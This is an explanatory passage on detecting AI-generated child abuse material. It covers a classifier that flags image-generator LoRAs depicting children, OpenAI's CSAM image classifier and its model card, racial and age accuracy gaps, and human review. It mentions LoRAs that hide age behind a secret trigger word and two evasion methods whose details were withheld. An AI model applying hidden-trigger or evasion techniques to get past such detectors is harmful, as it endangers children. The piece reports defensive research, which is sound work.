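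The classifier also gave sensible results on LoRAs unlike those in its training. It made no confident classifications on 627 LoRAs unrelated to age. When the researchers mixed adult and child faces in different proportions, its estimate that a LoRA depicted children rose with the share of child faces. It still detected the child LoRAs, with a score of 0.96, when the researchers hid age behind a secret trigger word.

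None of these tests included a LoRA made for CSAM. A detector that recognises childhood would presumably also flag a LoRA made for children's book illustrations, so a hosting site would need evidence of sexual content too. Nobody has shown that the two signals work together on real abuse LoRAs. The researchers did not test files that change only the part of the generator that reads text. They also found two further ways to evade the method, which worked moderately well, and withheld the details. Even so, a developer might be able to use this approach to build part of a detector from labels that anybody can supply without seeing abuse.

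### A classifier built from past cases

Another solution is to use judgements that authorised people have already made. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (16 November 2026) announced a free tool for detecting CSAM in images, including AI-generated ones. The tool estimates whether an image that is not in any database is abusive. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI trained and evaluated the tool with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, on access-controlled data from past cases.

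This tool has a model card, a document that describes how developers built and tested a model. The card is the first for any CSAM classifier, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, a nonprofit that builds safety software, worked with OpenAI on the launch. The card defines the tool's categories, gives basic details of the training and evaluation data, and reports accuracy by age, race and sex.

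OpenAI estimated that its new detection tool would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing one while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. Reviewers would look at 480 fewer images, so better detection also protects them. At fal, a company that tested the tool early, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the tool's high-confidence flags were previously unknown CSAM.

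The tool performs much worse on images of some children. Its main signal detected about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It also does worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video.

Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause. Past cases may contain too few images of Black children, in which case the classifier's gap would come from the people and systems that found those cases. They point out that OpenAI depends on data from third parties, and that a classifier trained on Britain's police database would probably perform differently. Outsiders can't tell whether rival tools have the same fault, because their developers don't publish such figures.

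People still make the final decision. To use the tool, an organisation must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center. An error at that stage could leave a child unprotected or lead to an innocent person being accused, so human review is justified even though it exposes reviewers to the material.

Gaussian probing and weight analysis detect what a model can probably do, and OpenAI's classifier detects what an image contains, but none of them teaches an image generator that abuse is wrong. Removing a LoRA from a site leaves the base model unchanged, and blocking an image doesn't change the generator's tendency to make it. A developer could try using the classifier's score as a training reward, but the generator would then have to produce abuse images for the classifier to score, which the law forbids. To change the generator, the developer has to use lawful material,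 such as requests labelled "refuse", and without a testing exemption it can't check the result by asking the generator for such images.
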